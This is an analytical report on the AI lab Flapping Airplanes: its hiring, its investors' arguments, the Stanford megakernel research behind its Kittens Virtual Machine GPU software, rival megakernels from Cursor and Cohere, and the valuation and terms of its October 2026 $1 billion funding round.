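The same reasoning shaped its hiring. Asher Spector doubted that experience training a trillion-parameter model would help someone invent a different way of training. He said the lab hired some experienced people but mostly looked for "the next generation", so it was not fully involved in the bidding for well-known researchers. GV described the recruits as high-school prodigies, math olympians and gritty researchers. Cahn, who called the company the "young person's AGI lab", wrote that it wanted people who would otherwise start a doctorate or join a quantitative trading firm. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) He said the lab would give them the independence and long time horizons of a doctorate while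 narrowing the pay gap between universities and big technology companies.

Cahn supports the preference for youth by citing Einstein, who was 26 when he published his most famous papers, but one physicist is not much evidence. A more practical reason is that a lab faces less competition for people without a reputation, although it also has less information for judging them.

### Why a model that needs less data might cost more to run

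TBPN's hosts asked whether data-efficient models would be smaller and cheaper to run. Asher Spector answered, "I slightly suspect bigger," and doubted that inference would cost less. TBPN Digest's summary credits this view to Smith, but in TBPN's *Netflix & AI Slop, Saudi Liquidity Crunch, Clawdbot Reactions* (2026), a second transcript of the show with its own speaker labels, the same speaker goes on to talk about his brother's experience as a co-founder of Prod. Asher Spector also made the comparison about a million-fold gain, which the summary connects with Smith.

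His reason was that the brain does much more calculation per token than a current model. A rough estimate somewhat supports this. At two operations per parameter, a model with Dwarkesh's 5 trillion parameters would need 10 trillion operations per token if it used every parameter. If each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses performs the equivalent of one operation a second, and a person takes in 2,000 words an hour, or about 0.74 tokens a second, then the brain performs about 135 trillion operations per token, more than 13 times as many as the model.

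This estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. For someone reading at 250 words a minute, it drops to 18 trillion, less than twice the model's figure. Nobody knows how many operations a synapse is equivalent to, and the brain also handles seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. Many large models, however, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, which would widen the gap.

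The ensembles that Kim and colleagues used to save data are a more direct reason to expect higher costs, because every model in an ensemble has to run. A method could also save data by having the model go over a problem many times before answering, and each pass would add to the cost.

High running costs aren't inevitable, since Kim and colleagues kept most of an ensemble's benefit when they distilled it into one small model. Asher Spector said it was too early to say anything definitive about the economics. If he is right about size, the lab's models would make most sense for jobs where data is scarce and each answer is valuable, such as designing an experiment, and least sense for answering millions of routine questions.

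### The investors' case

GV, Index and Sequoia each published their reasons for investing. All three own part of the lab and benefit if other investors and possible recruits think well of it. GV and Sequoia's David Cahn both end their posts by inviting researchers to join the lab. The posts are therefore better evidence of how the firms wanted to present their decision than of the lab's chances.

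Index relied most heavily on the founders. It opened by saying that with some entrepreneurs "it doesn't matter what they're building", and six of its nine paragraphs are about the three founders, with stories of first meetings and compliments from other founders. In one paragraph, on data efficiency, it argues from human learning that there may be new methods to discover. Its evidence that the founders could discover them is that they are clever, persuasive and good at attracting talented people. Prod is a real achievement of that kind, and recruiting matters a great deal to a new lab, but helping students start companies is a different skill from finding a replacement for the usual way of training models.

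GV discussed the idea at greater length. It accused the big labs of a "scale orthodoxy", the belief that more computing power and data will be enough to produce AGI, and predicted that the next leap would come from a different approach, but it didn't explain why that would be Flapping Airplanes' approach. GV also took the presence of investors who had backed the established labs as proof that newcomers could still win big. But an investor with shares in an established lab has reason to buy a small stake in a challenger even if it thinks the challenger will probably fail, because the stake would pay off if the established lab's methods fell behind.

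Cahn made the fullest case. He contrasted a "scaling" view, that society should put as much money as it can into larger versions of today's models, with a "research" view, that AGI is two or three breakthroughs away. He argued that people who hold the research view should fund projects that take five to ten years, including many that will probably fail, because together they widen the search. He worried that the big labs were drawing talent away from such work, and that this could delay AGI. He also thought the bottleneck was data rather than compute, although the lab was about to spend most of its money on compute. That spending is consistent with his view if the lab needs compute to search for a method that uses less data.

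Cahn's argument is a good reason for somebody to fund this kind of research, but he does not estimate the odds of success, which determine whether one lab is worth $1.5 billion. Suppose the company would be worth $50 billion if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. At $1.5 billion, an investor would break even on average with a 3% chance of success. An investor who wants 20% a year and expects to wait seven years would need a chance of nearly 11%, or more if later share sales reduced the investor's stake.

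None of the three posts describes an experiment, a prototype or a measured saving of data. This is unsurprising for a two-month-old company, and the investors may have seen private work that they did not describe. Ben Spector had already published a body of research on making GPUs run faster, but GV mentions only that he studied under Ré, and the other two posts omit his research.

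## The GPU software, from Stanford research to the Kittens Virtual Machine

Flapping Airplanes' own GPU software, the Kittens Virtual Machine (KVM), takes its name and apparently much of its design from earlier research, most of which Ben Spector did in Chris Ré's group at Stanford in 2024 and 2025. The research deals with the common problem that a GPU running a language model spends much of its time waiting. The Stanford group published its code and measurements, so the ideas behind the KVM are easier to examine than the KVM itself.

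### Why small kernels leave a GPU idle

Nvidia's H100, a common GPU in data centers, contains 132 processors called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Each SM has about 227 kilobytes of fast memory. A language model's parameters are far too large to fit there, so they stay in the GPU's main memory, which holds 80 gigabytes. To generate each token for one user, the GPU has to move every parameter from main memory to an SM, use it for one multiplication and one addition, and then discard it to make room for others.

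Moving the parameters takes much longer than the arithmetic. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, worked in May 2025 with a small Meta model that has 1.24 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 2.48 gigabytes, and an H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second from its main memory. The shortest possible time per token is therefore:

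2.48 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 0.00074 seconds, or 740 microseconds

This limits speed to about 1,350 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes about 2.5 billion operations, which a chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second could finish in 2.5 microseconds. Speed on this task therefore depends almost entirely on loading the parameters from memory without pause.

Two popular programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, used at most half of the H100's memory bandwidth. Both run the model as around a hundred separate kernels, and the GPU loses time between kernels.

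Some of the loss comes from SMs waiting for others to finish. A kernel divides its work into blocks, which the GPU assigns to the SMs, and the next kernel can't start until every block has finished. One step of the Llama model has 512 blocks. On a B200, a newer Nvidia chip with 148 SMs, three full rounds complete 444 of them. The other 68 run in a fourth round, while 80 SMs are idle. A kernel with 149 blocks can take twice as long on this chip as one with 148.

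Starting a kernel also takes time. The Stanford team measured about 2.1 microseconds per launch with a dummy kernel on an H100, or 1.3 with an Nvidia feature that records a series of launches and replays them. The new kernel then has to fetch its first parameters before it can calculate anything, which leaves the chip idle for thousands of clock cycles.

Losing a few microseconds per kernel matters because each token takes 112 kernel launches, seven for each of the model's 16 layers. The team assumed a loss of 5 microseconds per kernel, which it considered optimistic. That adds 560 microseconds to the minimum of 740 and cuts the speed to about 770 tokens a second, 57% of the limit. The same loss would hardly matter for a kernel that ran for 500 microseconds, so the problem is worst for small models with few users.

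### How a megakernel works

The Stanford team replaced the hundred or so kernels with one megakernel, which the GPU launches once per token. Every SM runs an interpreter that reads instructions from a queue and carries them out in order. Each instruction is a piece of work about the size of a block, such as part of a matrix multiplication. Seven types of instruction are enough for the whole Llama model. A Python program prepares each SM's queue in advance, and the GPU can reuse it for hundreds of tokens.

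The queue lets an SM start its next instruction early. The parameters don't depend on what the user typed, so the SM can fetch those it will need next while it is still writing out its current results. To make room for them, the team divided most of each SM's fast memory into 13 pages of 16 kilobytes each. Each instruction requests the pages it needs and releases them as it finishes with them, and the interpreter passes the free pages to the next instruction.

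With separate kernels, everything an earlier kernel calculated is ready when the next one starts. In a megakernel, an SM could reach an instruction before another SM has finished calculating its inputs. The team used counters in main memory to make instructions wait for their inputs. For example, if an instruction needs the results of eight others, a counter starts at zero and each of the eight adds one when it finishes. The instruction that needs them waits until the counter reaches eight.

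Counters also let an SM wait for only the results it needs. In one step of the Llama model, the team split the intermediate results into four chunks, each with its own counter. An SM that needed only one chunk could start as soon as that chunk was ready, whereas a separate kernel would have waited for all four.

However, counters are hard to debug. The AI company Cohere later built a megakernel on the Stanford design, and Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) describes the main danger. A counter records how many signals have arrived but not where they came from. If one instruction signals the wrong number of times, parts of the program can get out of sync and freeze much later.

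On an H100, the Stanford megakernel used 78% of the GPU's memory bandwidth. That works out to about 950 microseconds per token, or roughly 1,050 tokens a second, compared with the minimum of 740 microseconds per token. It was more than 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM.

The megakernel was further from the limit on the B200, where the memory would allow about 3,000 tokens a second, or one every 333 microseconds. The team reported a time of just under 680 microseconds, but its published breakdown adds up to 600. Waiting for parameters took only 30 microseconds of that, so the megakernel had nearly eliminated the delay it was designed to remove. Storing and reloading intermediate results took 250 microseconds, and the calculations took 200. Each instruction depended on the one before, and with a single user the SMs had little else to do while they waited.

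### From ThunderKittens to ParallelKittens

The megakernels grew out of a library for writing ordinary kernels, described in *ThunderKittens* (Spector, Arora and colleagues, October 2024). The library's basic unit is a tile, a grid of 16 by 16 numbers, because GPUs have special hardware for multiplying grids of numbers. The programmer writes short functions to load tiles, calculate with them and store the results, and the library coordinates the work so that loading and calculation overlap.

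ThunderKittens matched the best existing kernels for matrix multiplication and for running standard attention. Its kernels were up to 8 times as fast as the strongest alternatives for state space models and up to 14 times as fast for linear attention, two less common substitutes for standard attention that need less calculation on long texts. These gains are for single steps, so a whole model would speed up by less. The team was small and included undergraduates who had never programmed a GPU in Nvidia's language, CUDA.

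*We Bought the Whole GPU*, published by Spector, Juravsky and colleagues in September 2025, applied the megakernel to a much larger job, running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s that handled thousands of requests at once. Reading parameters was no longer the only bottleneck. Matrix multiplication kept the arithmetic units busy, other steps depended on memory speed, and the GPUs also had to exchange results. A series of kernels tends to use these resources one after another, but the megakernel used them at the same time. On a set of 65,536 prompts, it processed 23,468 tokens a second, 22% more than SGLang's 19,170.

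The team tested three techniques by removing each in turn. Pipelining loads the data for the next instruction early, as in the smaller megakernel. A shared queue gives the next instruction to whichever SM is free, instead of assigning each SM a list in advance. Interleaving mixes different kinds of instruction, so some SMs exchange data while others multiply.

| Requests processed together | Speed lost without pipelining | Speed lost without the shared queue | Speed lost without interleaving |
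|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.5% | −1.9% (a gain) | 0.1% |
| 2,048 | 6.6% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| 4,096 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 8,192 | 6.1% | 14.2% | 6.4% |

Of the three, the shared queue helped most with 8,192 requests but slightly hurt performance with 1,024. The team had not used one for the small Llama model because its instructions were so short that fetching each from a shared queue would have taken too long. The best design depends on the workload, so it is hard to write one piece of software that is fast for every workload.

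The researchers released the code with a warning that it was sensitive to compiler versions and GPU setup and that they would not support it. They had designed a separate set of instructions for each of the two Llama models, which they found very hard. They wanted to develop a more general set and have the scheduling program on the CPU make more of the decisions, which they thought might make megakernels practical for training.

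In a companion post, *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?*, Spector, Juravsky and colleagues went further and proposed an interpreter that could run many kinds of model on many kinds of chip. Engineers without deep knowledge of CUDA could then write fast systems, and supporting a new chip might only require a new version of the interpreter. The proposal closely resembles the KVM, and the post appeared about two months before Spector and his co-founders started the lab.

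*ParallelKittens* (Sul, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the last of the Stanford projects, came out on 19 November 2025, around the time Flapping Airplanes was founded. It extended ThunderKittens to groups of GPUs. Nvidia's B200 chip did arithmetic 7.2 times as fast as its A100, but the links between GPUs in the same server were only three times as fast, so GPUs increasingly had to wait for one another. ParallelKittens was up to 2.33 times as fast as the strongest alternatives when GPUs divided up the data or the matrices, and up to 1.22 times as fast for models that send tokens to different GPUs. When GPUs divided up long texts, it was up to 4.08 times as fast as software built on general communication libraries. It was about as fast as the best hand-tuned kernels, but needed fewer than 50 extra lines of GPU code for each kernel.

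Ben Spector is the first author of ThunderKittens and both Llama megakernels, and the third author of ParallelKittens. Stuart Sul, the first author of ParallelKittens, also worked on both megakernels and now works at Cursor. Sul and colleagues write in a blog post introducing ParallelKittens that the group also adapted ThunderKittens to Apple and AMD chips. Flapping Airplanes therefore has the main author of this research, but its competitors have access to the published code, and at least one of his closest collaborators works for a competitor.

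### The Kittens Virtual Machine and Doom

Flapping Airplanes' staff described the KVM in posts on 21 October 2026, the day of the funding announcement, which the news site Digg reproduced. They said that it is a persistent runtime, meaning a program that stays on the GPU and carries out its own set of instructions. They also said that it reaches high speed without hand-tuned kernels and can pack several workloads into one kernel. Aidan Smith told Bloomberg that the company was writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, according to Stanciuc. (Nvidia is an investor in the lab.)

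A virtual machine is a program that imitates a processor. Programs written for it run on any real chip that has a version of it. They usually run more slowly this way, because the virtual machine has to read and interpret each instruction. The slowdown was acceptable for the Stanford team because its instructions were large. In the 70-billion-parameter model they often took 100 microseconds or more, and an SM could prepare for the next one in the meantime. This pipelining reduced the extra pause in matrix multiplication between two particular instructions from 10.2 microseconds to 3.4.

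The claim about hand-tuned kernels is the boldest of the three. The Stanford researchers wrote the instructions for both Llama megakernels by hand. Cohere advises engineers to start with kernels that are already fast on their own, because a megakernel removes the waste between steps but doesn't speed up the steps themselves. To run a new model quickly without hand tuning, the KVM would need either a set of fast instructions general enough for most models or a program that writes new ones automatically.

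Running several workloads on one chip could be especially useful to a lab that runs many small experiments. A step with 66 blocks occupies only half of an H100's 132 SMs, so a second experiment could use the rest. The five separately trained models in the best ensemble from Kim and colleagues' data-efficiency study could also share chips. Sharing would work well when one job is limited by memory bandwidth and the other by arithmetic, but two jobs limited by memory bandwidth would mostly slow each other down.

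The lab demonstrated the idea with Doom, a shooting game from 1993. Barber (2026), who works at Meta, writes in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible* that the framework ran efficient forward and backward passes while playing Doom. He thinks the demonstration helped the company raise its $1 billion.

Only training needs a backward pass, the step that calculates the changes to the parameters. Both Llama megakernels only ran finished models, and the Stanford team had mentioned training as a possibility for later, so the demonstration goes beyond what the team had published. Choosing a game also makes some sense, because a game involves many small decisions that depend on what the player has just done, whereas a language model mostly repeats the same large multiplications. Software that handles both at once must have a fairly flexible set of instructions and some way to keep unrelated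 jobs apart.

But Doom is a poor test of speed. Home computers could run it in 1993, so it needs only a tiny share of a modern GPU, and training would barely slow down even if the KVM divided the chip badly. Two demanding training jobs would be a better test. If each took an hour alone and both together took an hour and a half, the chip would do a third more work per hour. A buyer would also want to know how fast the KVM trains a standard model compared with ordinary software. Barber calls the passes efficient but gives no figures, and the lab does not appear to have published a benchmark, a paper or the KVM's code since the announcement.

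### What GPU software can do for data efficiency

A replacement for gradient descent, or any other new way of learning, may run badly on software tuned for today's models. The best evidence for this is in the ThunderKittens paper, where Spector and colleagues argued that new types of model were running far below their potential because nobody had written good kernels for them. Their gains on linear attention and state space models support this argument.

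Even standard attention, which nearly every large language model uses, had this problem. The leading kernel for it lost 47% of its performance when engineers moved it to the H100, and a version designed for that chip came out more than two years after the chip. A learning method that only one lab uses would have no outside engineers working on it.

Slow software can lead a researcher to reject a good idea. Suppose a new method needs half as many tokens as the standard one but takes five times as long to process each. A run would take 2.5 times as long, and a researcher with a fixed budget would probably drop the method. If better kernels made it four times as fast, the run would take 63% as long as the standard one.

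Speeding up one step speeds up the whole experiment by a smaller factor. If linear attention took up half the running time, a 14-fold speedup of that step would make the experiment about 1.9 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. That is still a large gain for a lab whose plan depends on running many experiments.

However, the methods that have saved data in published experiments hardly needed new software. Repeating text, using stronger weight decay, training ensembles and masking tokens all work with existing kernels, although ensembles need more computing power. Training with most connections held at zero could benefit more from new software, because a GPU multiplies by the zeros unless a special kernel skips them. But this method reduces the amount of computation needed, rather than the amount of text.

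The hardware also limits what software can do. Spector and colleagues noted that the matrix units on the A100 and H100 can do 16 times as many operations a second as the general-purpose ones. A learning method that can't use matrix multiplication could reach only about a sixteenth of the chip's arithmetic speed, however good its kernels were. The KVM would be most useful for methods that arrange matrix multiplications in unusual ways. If the brain's way of learning looks nothing like matrix multiplication, imitating it closely on these chips will be slow.

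### What another 10% is worth

The software could be commercially valuable even without new learning methods. Asher Spector said that getting another 10% from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". The lab plans to eventually sell its technology to make AI cheaper for other companies, according to Stanciuc.

A company that gets 10% more work from each chip needs about 9% fewer chips for the same work (1 − 1/1.1). If it spent a hypothetical $1 billion a year on chips, it would save about $91 million. It might instead keep all its chips and do 10% more work, which is more likely if chips are as scarce as Spector expects.

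The full saving requires a 10% gain on everything the chips do. If the software speeds up only half the running time by 10%, the saving falls to 4.5%, or about $45 million. If free software already offered 8% more performance, a rival product offering 10% would save the customer only another $17 million. Stanford, Cursor and Cohere have all published megakernel code, so free software could be a real competitor.

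A 10% gain would do little for the data problem. If each chip did 10% more work, training an ensemble of five models would take about 4.5 times as many chips as one model takes now, instead of five times. To make methods like this affordable, the lab would need software several times as fast. That is plausible for unusual methods with bad kernels, but much less so for standard methods that engineers have been tuning for years.

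### How hard the software is to match

Other companies have built fast megakernels without the KVM. In August 2026, Cursor released one for training mixture-of-experts models. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains hundreds of small networks, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. The experts are on different GPUs, so tokens constantly travel between chips, and these layers could take more than half of Cursor's training time. *Mixture-of-Kittens*, by Sul, Brown and colleagues, describes a single kernel that handles both the calculation and the communication on racks of 72 GPUs.

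The kernel ran a single layer's forward pass up to 2.37 times as fast as the fastest public alternative, and its backward pass up to 1.78 times as fast. In full training on 512 GPUs, speed rose 41%, from 761 tokens a second per GPU with Cursor's earlier software to 1,070. The same amount of training would therefore take 29% fewer GPU-hours. Cursor now uses the kernel on tens of thousands of GPUs.

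Much of the gain came from details of this layer and these machines. For example, in most existing software, the GPU that holds a token sends it to the GPU that needs it. The team found that when the receiving GPU fetched tokens instead, the delay in signalling their arrival fell from 103 microseconds to 18, because that GPU could already detect when its own request was complete. The racks' ordinary processors were also slow compared with their GPUs, so the team designed the kernel to avoid waiting for those processors. A general system would have to find choices like these automatically or lose some of the speed.

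The Cursor team's comments on its method are awkward for Flapping Airplanes. Sul helped build the Stanford megakernels, so he knows what a framework offers. He and his colleagues write that a year earlier they needed a layer of simplified abstractions to write a megakernel, but this time they used no framework and worked through the details with help from AI agents. They also write that AI now produces almost all of their simpler kernels.

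In September 2026, Cohere released a megakernel and a complete serving system built around it. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion for each token. With a long prompt, one H100 could generate at most about 470 tokens a second for a single user. vLLM reached 185, and the megakernel reached 292, 1.58 times as fast as vLLM and 62% of the limit. With real requests in batches of up to eight, the megakernel was 1.25 to 1.41 times as fast as vLLM.

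The system can't yet handle more than eight requests at once, and it has to stop generating while it reads a new prompt. Cohere nevertheless says that megakernels are much easier to write than people think. Its engineers wrote theirs in a single CUDA file. They replaced the Stanford team's system of memory pages, which had caused bugs and slowed the program down, with simpler ways to load parameters early.

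Cohere's tests also suggest that scheduling would be a hard problem for a general runtime. Running the same instructions in a different order gave correct answers but was up to 19% slower. Placing related instructions on the same SM should have reduced data movement, but it made the program 1% to 2% slower. The engineers couldn't fully explain why their best order was the fastest. If experts can't predict a good order for one model on one chip, a runtime for many models will probably have to find good orders by trial and error.

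AI agents are good at that kind of search. Barber describes a compiler from the cloud company Together that uses agents to optimize the code for running models. Together found that its agents could achieve more with the full source code than with a simplified description of it, because the description couldn't express some of the best optimizations. Starting the agents with strategies written by experts worked less well than just telling them to make the model as fast as possible. Barber doesn't report how much faster the finished code was.

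They also suggest a risk for the KVM, whose instruction set is another simplified layer between the programmer and the chip. An agent restricted to those instructions might miss an optimization that it would find with access to the whole chip.

The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for AI models, defend shared layers. In the passages Barber quotes, they argue that agents shouldn't have to rebuild the same tools for every kernel, and that a common language makes it possible to check whether a kernel is correct. Such checks are especially important for megakernels, because a mistake in the counters can be hard to find by running the program. Barber doesn't want to name a winner, since the agents are changing as quickly as the tools.

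He also mentions that someone quickly posted an open-source imitation of the Doom demonstration. The imitation is weak evidence that the KVM is easy to copy, because the lab published no speed for an imitator to match, and copying how a demonstration looks is much easier than matching the KVM's performance on real training runs.

The best reply to these examples is that a general runtime is a different product from a single fast kernel. Cursor's megakernel handles one type of layer on one type of rack, and Cohere's handles one model on one GPU. If the KVM can run a model quickly on the day a researcher invents it, neither megakernel is a substitute.

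A runtime that speeds up code immediately would be most valuable for short experiments. Suppose a test of a new idea takes three days with ordinary software. A custom kernel that doubles the speed saves a day and a half, but if it takes two days to write and check, the researcher loses half a day overall. A runtime that is immediately 1.5 times as fast saves a day. Flapping Airplanes expects to try many ideas and abandon most of them, so it is close to the ideal user of its own software.

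A custom kernel is often the better choice for a big customer with one important model. At $3 per GPU per hour, training on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days costs about $65 million. A custom kernel that is 10% faster than the general runtime saves nearly $6 million on that run, enough to pay several engineers to write it. Agents make custom kernels cheaper to write, so smaller jobs will justify them too. To sell the KVM to the companies that spend most on chips, the lab would need it to run nearly as fast as custom kernels, and it has not yet published a comparison with any custom kernel.

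## The October 2026 round: terms, investors and price

### From the July talks to the announcement

Forbes reported on 31 July 2026 that Flapping Airplanes was in talks to raise hundreds of millions of dollars at a $5 billion valuation, with Index and Lux leading. Less than twelve weeks later, the two firms led the $1 billion round at a higher valuation. In between, Index raised $2 billion to invest in more AI companies, according to Stanciuc. Neither Index nor Lux has published the size of its investment.

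On 21 October, the company announced the $1 billion round and its two lead investors, and gave hiring as a reason for raising the money. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported the $6 billion valuation and the participation of Sequoia, GV and Kleiner Perkins. Other outlets named more investors and gave an approximate number of staff, often without citing a source.

The round is very large for a Series A. Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, cites figures from Dealroom, which tracks startups, that put it in the top 1% by size of 3,497 comparable early-stage US rounds. AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026) counted $4.3 billion of new US funding in the week of the announcement, and Flapping Airplanes raised nearly a quarter of it. Only Tenstorrent, a chip designer founded in 2016, raised more that week.

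### The investors

Index already owned shares from the seed round, so a high price in October also raised the paper value of those shares. Lux is not among the four seed investors that Harvard Statistics named. If Lux owned no shares before October, it had good reason to bargain for a low price, so its agreement is better evidence than Index's of what an outsider would pay.

Sequoia and GV were also seed investors, and they may have bought shares in October only to keep their percentages from falling. If the round sold a sixth of the company for $1 billion, an investor with 4% would have had to buy $40 million of the new shares to keep that percentage. It is impossible to tell whether either firm's stake grew, stayed level or shrank without knowing how much it invested. *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion at $6 Billion Valuation* (Shaw, 2026) quotes Sequoia's David Cahn calling the lab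 "a one-of-one company" in a field where so many labs "can get lost in the noise".

Nvidia is an investor, but the date of its investment is less certain. Stanciuc mentions the stake without giving a date. Bipsiq's *Flapping Airplanes Raises $1 Billion in Series A at $6 Billion Valuation* (2026) lists Nvidia, Valor and Atreides Management as investors in the October round, but gives no source.

Nvidia could benefit from Flapping Airplanes' software even though it would let customers do the same work with fewer chips. Rojas suggests that cheaper training could bring Nvidia more buyers. While chips are scarce, customers would also probably use the software to do more work, not to buy fewer chips. But a general runtime could make it easier to switch to another company's chips, as Ben Spector and his Stanford colleagues hoped theirs might. A small stake gives Nvidia some protection against that,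 and perhaps an early look at the software.

AlleyWatch lists 26 backers of the company, without separating the seed round from the Series A. The list omits Menlo Ventures, which GV and Harvard Statistics both counted as a seed investor, so it is probably incomplete. It includes several investors from finance: the hedge fund manager Steven Cohen, Jump Trading, and XTX Ventures, the investment arm of the trading firm XTX Markets.

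The trading firms among the investors could also become customers, because Asher Spector said in January that trading needs data-efficient models. But trading firms invest in other AI companies too, so their investment here is weak evidence that they have seen the lab's methods work on prices. The same week's list shows XTX Markets and Virtu Financial as backers of Tenstorrent, and Citadel Securities as a backer of ASI, which makes software for managing physical operations.

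Mark Xu, a partner at Index, joined the board, according to Shaw and Bipsiq. Directors usually approve large spending and new share sales, and they can replace the chief executive, who is Ben Spector at Flapping Airplanes. Neither account gives the size of the board or mentions a seat for Lux, so it is unclear how much influence Index gained.

### Whether $6 billion includes the new money

Bloomberg's figure could be the company's value before or after the $1 billion investment. Bipsiq calls it post-money, again without a source, and the company has not said which it is.

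The July report gives some support to the post-money reading. If the $5 billion that Forbes reported was a pre-money valuation, adding $1 billion gives exactly $6 billion, and the investors bought more shares at the price under discussion in July. However, the $5 billion could have been a post-money figure for a smaller round, with the price rising as more investors asked to join. Companies also like to quote post-money figures because they are larger. The $6 billion is more likely to be post-money, but the evidence is thin.

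It is also unclear whether January's $1.5 billion valuation included the $180 million seed investment. The table gives the results for each combination, assuming the company issued no other shares between the rounds.

| | If $6 billion is post-money | If $6 billion is pre-money |
|---|---|---|
| Value before the new money | $5 billion | $6 billion |
| Value after the new money | $6 billion | $7 billion |
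| Share of the company sold for $1 billion | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| October share price as a multiple of January's, if $1.5 billion was post-money | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| The same multiple, if $1.5 billion was pre-money | 3.0 | 3.6 |

The published valuation quadrupled, as the press reported, from $1.5 billion to $6 billion. If both figures are post-money, the shares that existed before October rose only 3.3 times in value, from $1.5 billion to $5 billion, because the other $1 billion is the cash that investors had just paid in. The seed investors' $180 million of shares would be worth $600 million on paper, compared with $720 million if the price per share had quadrupled.

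New shares reserved for future employees could lower the multiple further. Startups often create them just before a round, and the agreed valuation includes them. Suppose they made up 10% of the lab after the round. At a post-money valuation of $6 billion, the buyers would hold 16.7%, which leaves 73.3%, or $4.4 billion, for everyone who owned shares in January. Their shares would then be worth 2.9 times their January value.

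### What changed in nine months

Even a threefold rise needs explaining, because the lab still had no product or revenue. Rojas thinks investors in companies like this are paying for particular researchers and the chance that they find a cheaper way to build AI. The lab had grown from 11 people in January, according to TBPN Digest, to what Index calls "a couple dozen". If both valuations are post-money, subtracting the new cash from each shows that the price per employee rose from $120 million ($1.32 billion ÷ 11) to about $208 million ($5 billion ÷ 24). Hiring would then account for about 42% of the increase in the company's value if each recruit were worth as much as each of the first 11, which is doubtful because three of those 11 were the founders.

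The lab had also shown the KVM, which the founders call the most complete megakernel framework, according to Shaw. Even without published measurements, the KVM is more than the lab had to show in January.

Investors who pay a higher price need either a better chance of success or a larger payoff. In the earlier example, where success makes the company worth $50 billion, a price of $6 billion instead of $1.5 billion raises the break-even chance of success from 3% to 12%. For an investor who wants 20% a year over seven years, the required chance rises from nearly 11% to 43%. If success would make the company worth $200 billion, that investor would again need only nearly 11% at the $6 billion price. These figures ignore later share sales, which would raise the required chance, and any cash left over after a failure, which would lower it.

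The Series A also put more money at risk. In January, an investor who thought the research deserved a try could see the $180 million seed round as the cost of testing it. The October round was nearly six times as large, and the lab had still not published an answer to the question the seed round was meant to explore.

### What the money is for

In October, the lab described its business mainly as saving inputs. Rojas quotes Asher Spector telling Bloomberg that the most successful company would be the one that can "squeeze the most out of the inputs". Brandon Reeves of Lux said that "getting more out of what we have" would be crucial, according to Shaw. In January, the founders had talked more about jobs that existing models can't learn because there is too little data.

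Data efficiency and GPU software were both part of the plan from early on, but the software now gets more attention. EconoTimes describes Flapping Airplanes' work only in terms of the software. Software that speeds up existing models could reach customers sooner than a new way of learning, which the lab would first have to invent.

The lab plans to sell its technology eventually, so that other companies can use AI more cheaply. It has given no date or price. Rojas writes that the founders admit sales are years away, but the remarks he quotes from Asher Spector contain no timetable.

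Hiring is the only purpose the company is known to have stated for the $1 billion. DoNews' *Flapping Airplanes获10亿美元A轮融资* (2026) also lists computing infrastructure, but the item carries a notice that an AI model wrote it. Spending on computing is still plausible, because the lab could hardly spend $1 billion on salaries. If it grew to 100 people at an assumed cost of $1 million each a year, the money would cover payroll for a decade. Asher Spector had also said that the seed money was mainly for compute.

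### How much computing $1 billion buys

At the $3 per GPU-hour assumed earlier for the seed money, $1 billion buys 333 million GPU-hours, enough to run about 38,000 GPUs for a year. The lab can't spend everything on GPUs, and it will want the money to last. If it set aside $250 million for staff and other costs and spread the rest evenly over four years, it could rent about 7,100 GPUs throughout.

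The result depends heavily on the hourly price, which varies with chip type and contract length. At $2 an hour, $1 billion rents 57,000 GPUs for a year, and at $5 it rents 23,000. A newer chip may cost more per hour but less per unit of work.

HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company, estimates that its planned expansion with Nvidia will use about 27,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes. Renting that many for a year at $3 an hour each would cost $710 million. One of the largest developers, renting 100,000 GPUs at the same price, would spend $2.6 billion a year, so Flapping Airplanes' whole round would cover about four and a half months of its rent. Actual spending could be well above or below this, since the biggest developers negotiate their own prices and also need chips to serve their users.

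The number of experiments the money could pay for matters more to the lab's plan. The next table is based on a GPU that performs a thousand trillion operations a second at full speed, runs at 40% utilization and costs $3 an hour.

| Training run | Operations | Cost | Number of runs for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of Kim and colleagues (five models of 1.4 billion parameters, 200 million tokens) | 1.3 × 10^20 | $270 | 3.7 million |
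| One model of 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | $1.2 million | about 820 |
| One run of 10^26 operations, which the largest runs probably passed in 2025 | 10^26 | $208 million | 4.8 |

Money therefore hardly limits small experiments, because a couple of dozen people couldn't design and interpret millions of them, even if AI agents did much of the routine work. The lab could afford four runs the size of the largest of 2025, with little left for anything else. A failed run would cost more than the entire seed round.

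The extra money makes the most difference in the middle of the table. Some methods help small models but help less as models grow, as Qin and colleagues found with repeated and reworded text, and others may work only at a larger scale. At $1.2 million a run, the lab could test dozens of its best ideas on models of 70 billion parameters for less than a tenth of the round. Fifty such tests would have used a third of the seed money.

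The lab can also be the first user of its own software. If it spends $750 million on computing and the KVM gets 10% more work from each chip, the extra work is worth $75 million at the rental price. That is a good return on a few engineers' time, but it is far below the $3.5 billion rise in the value of the existing shares. The investors must therefore expect the lab to sell the software widely or find something more valuable.

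### Terms that remain private

The company and its investors have not disclosed what rights come with the new shares. A simple liquidation preference would let the October investors take back their $1 billion in a sale instead of receiving their share of the price. If the post-money valuation was $6 billion, their 16.7% share of a $2 billion sale would be $333 million, so they would take the $1 billion. The preference would make a $6 billion valuation less risky to accept than it looks, because the investors would recover all their money from any sale above $1 billion, provided that no one else's claim comes first.

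It is also unknown whether the company has received all the money. Investors sometimes hold back part of the total until a startup reaches an agreed goal. If half of the $1 billion depended on a research result, the lab could count on only $500 million for now. Such a goal would also indicate what the investors expect and when.

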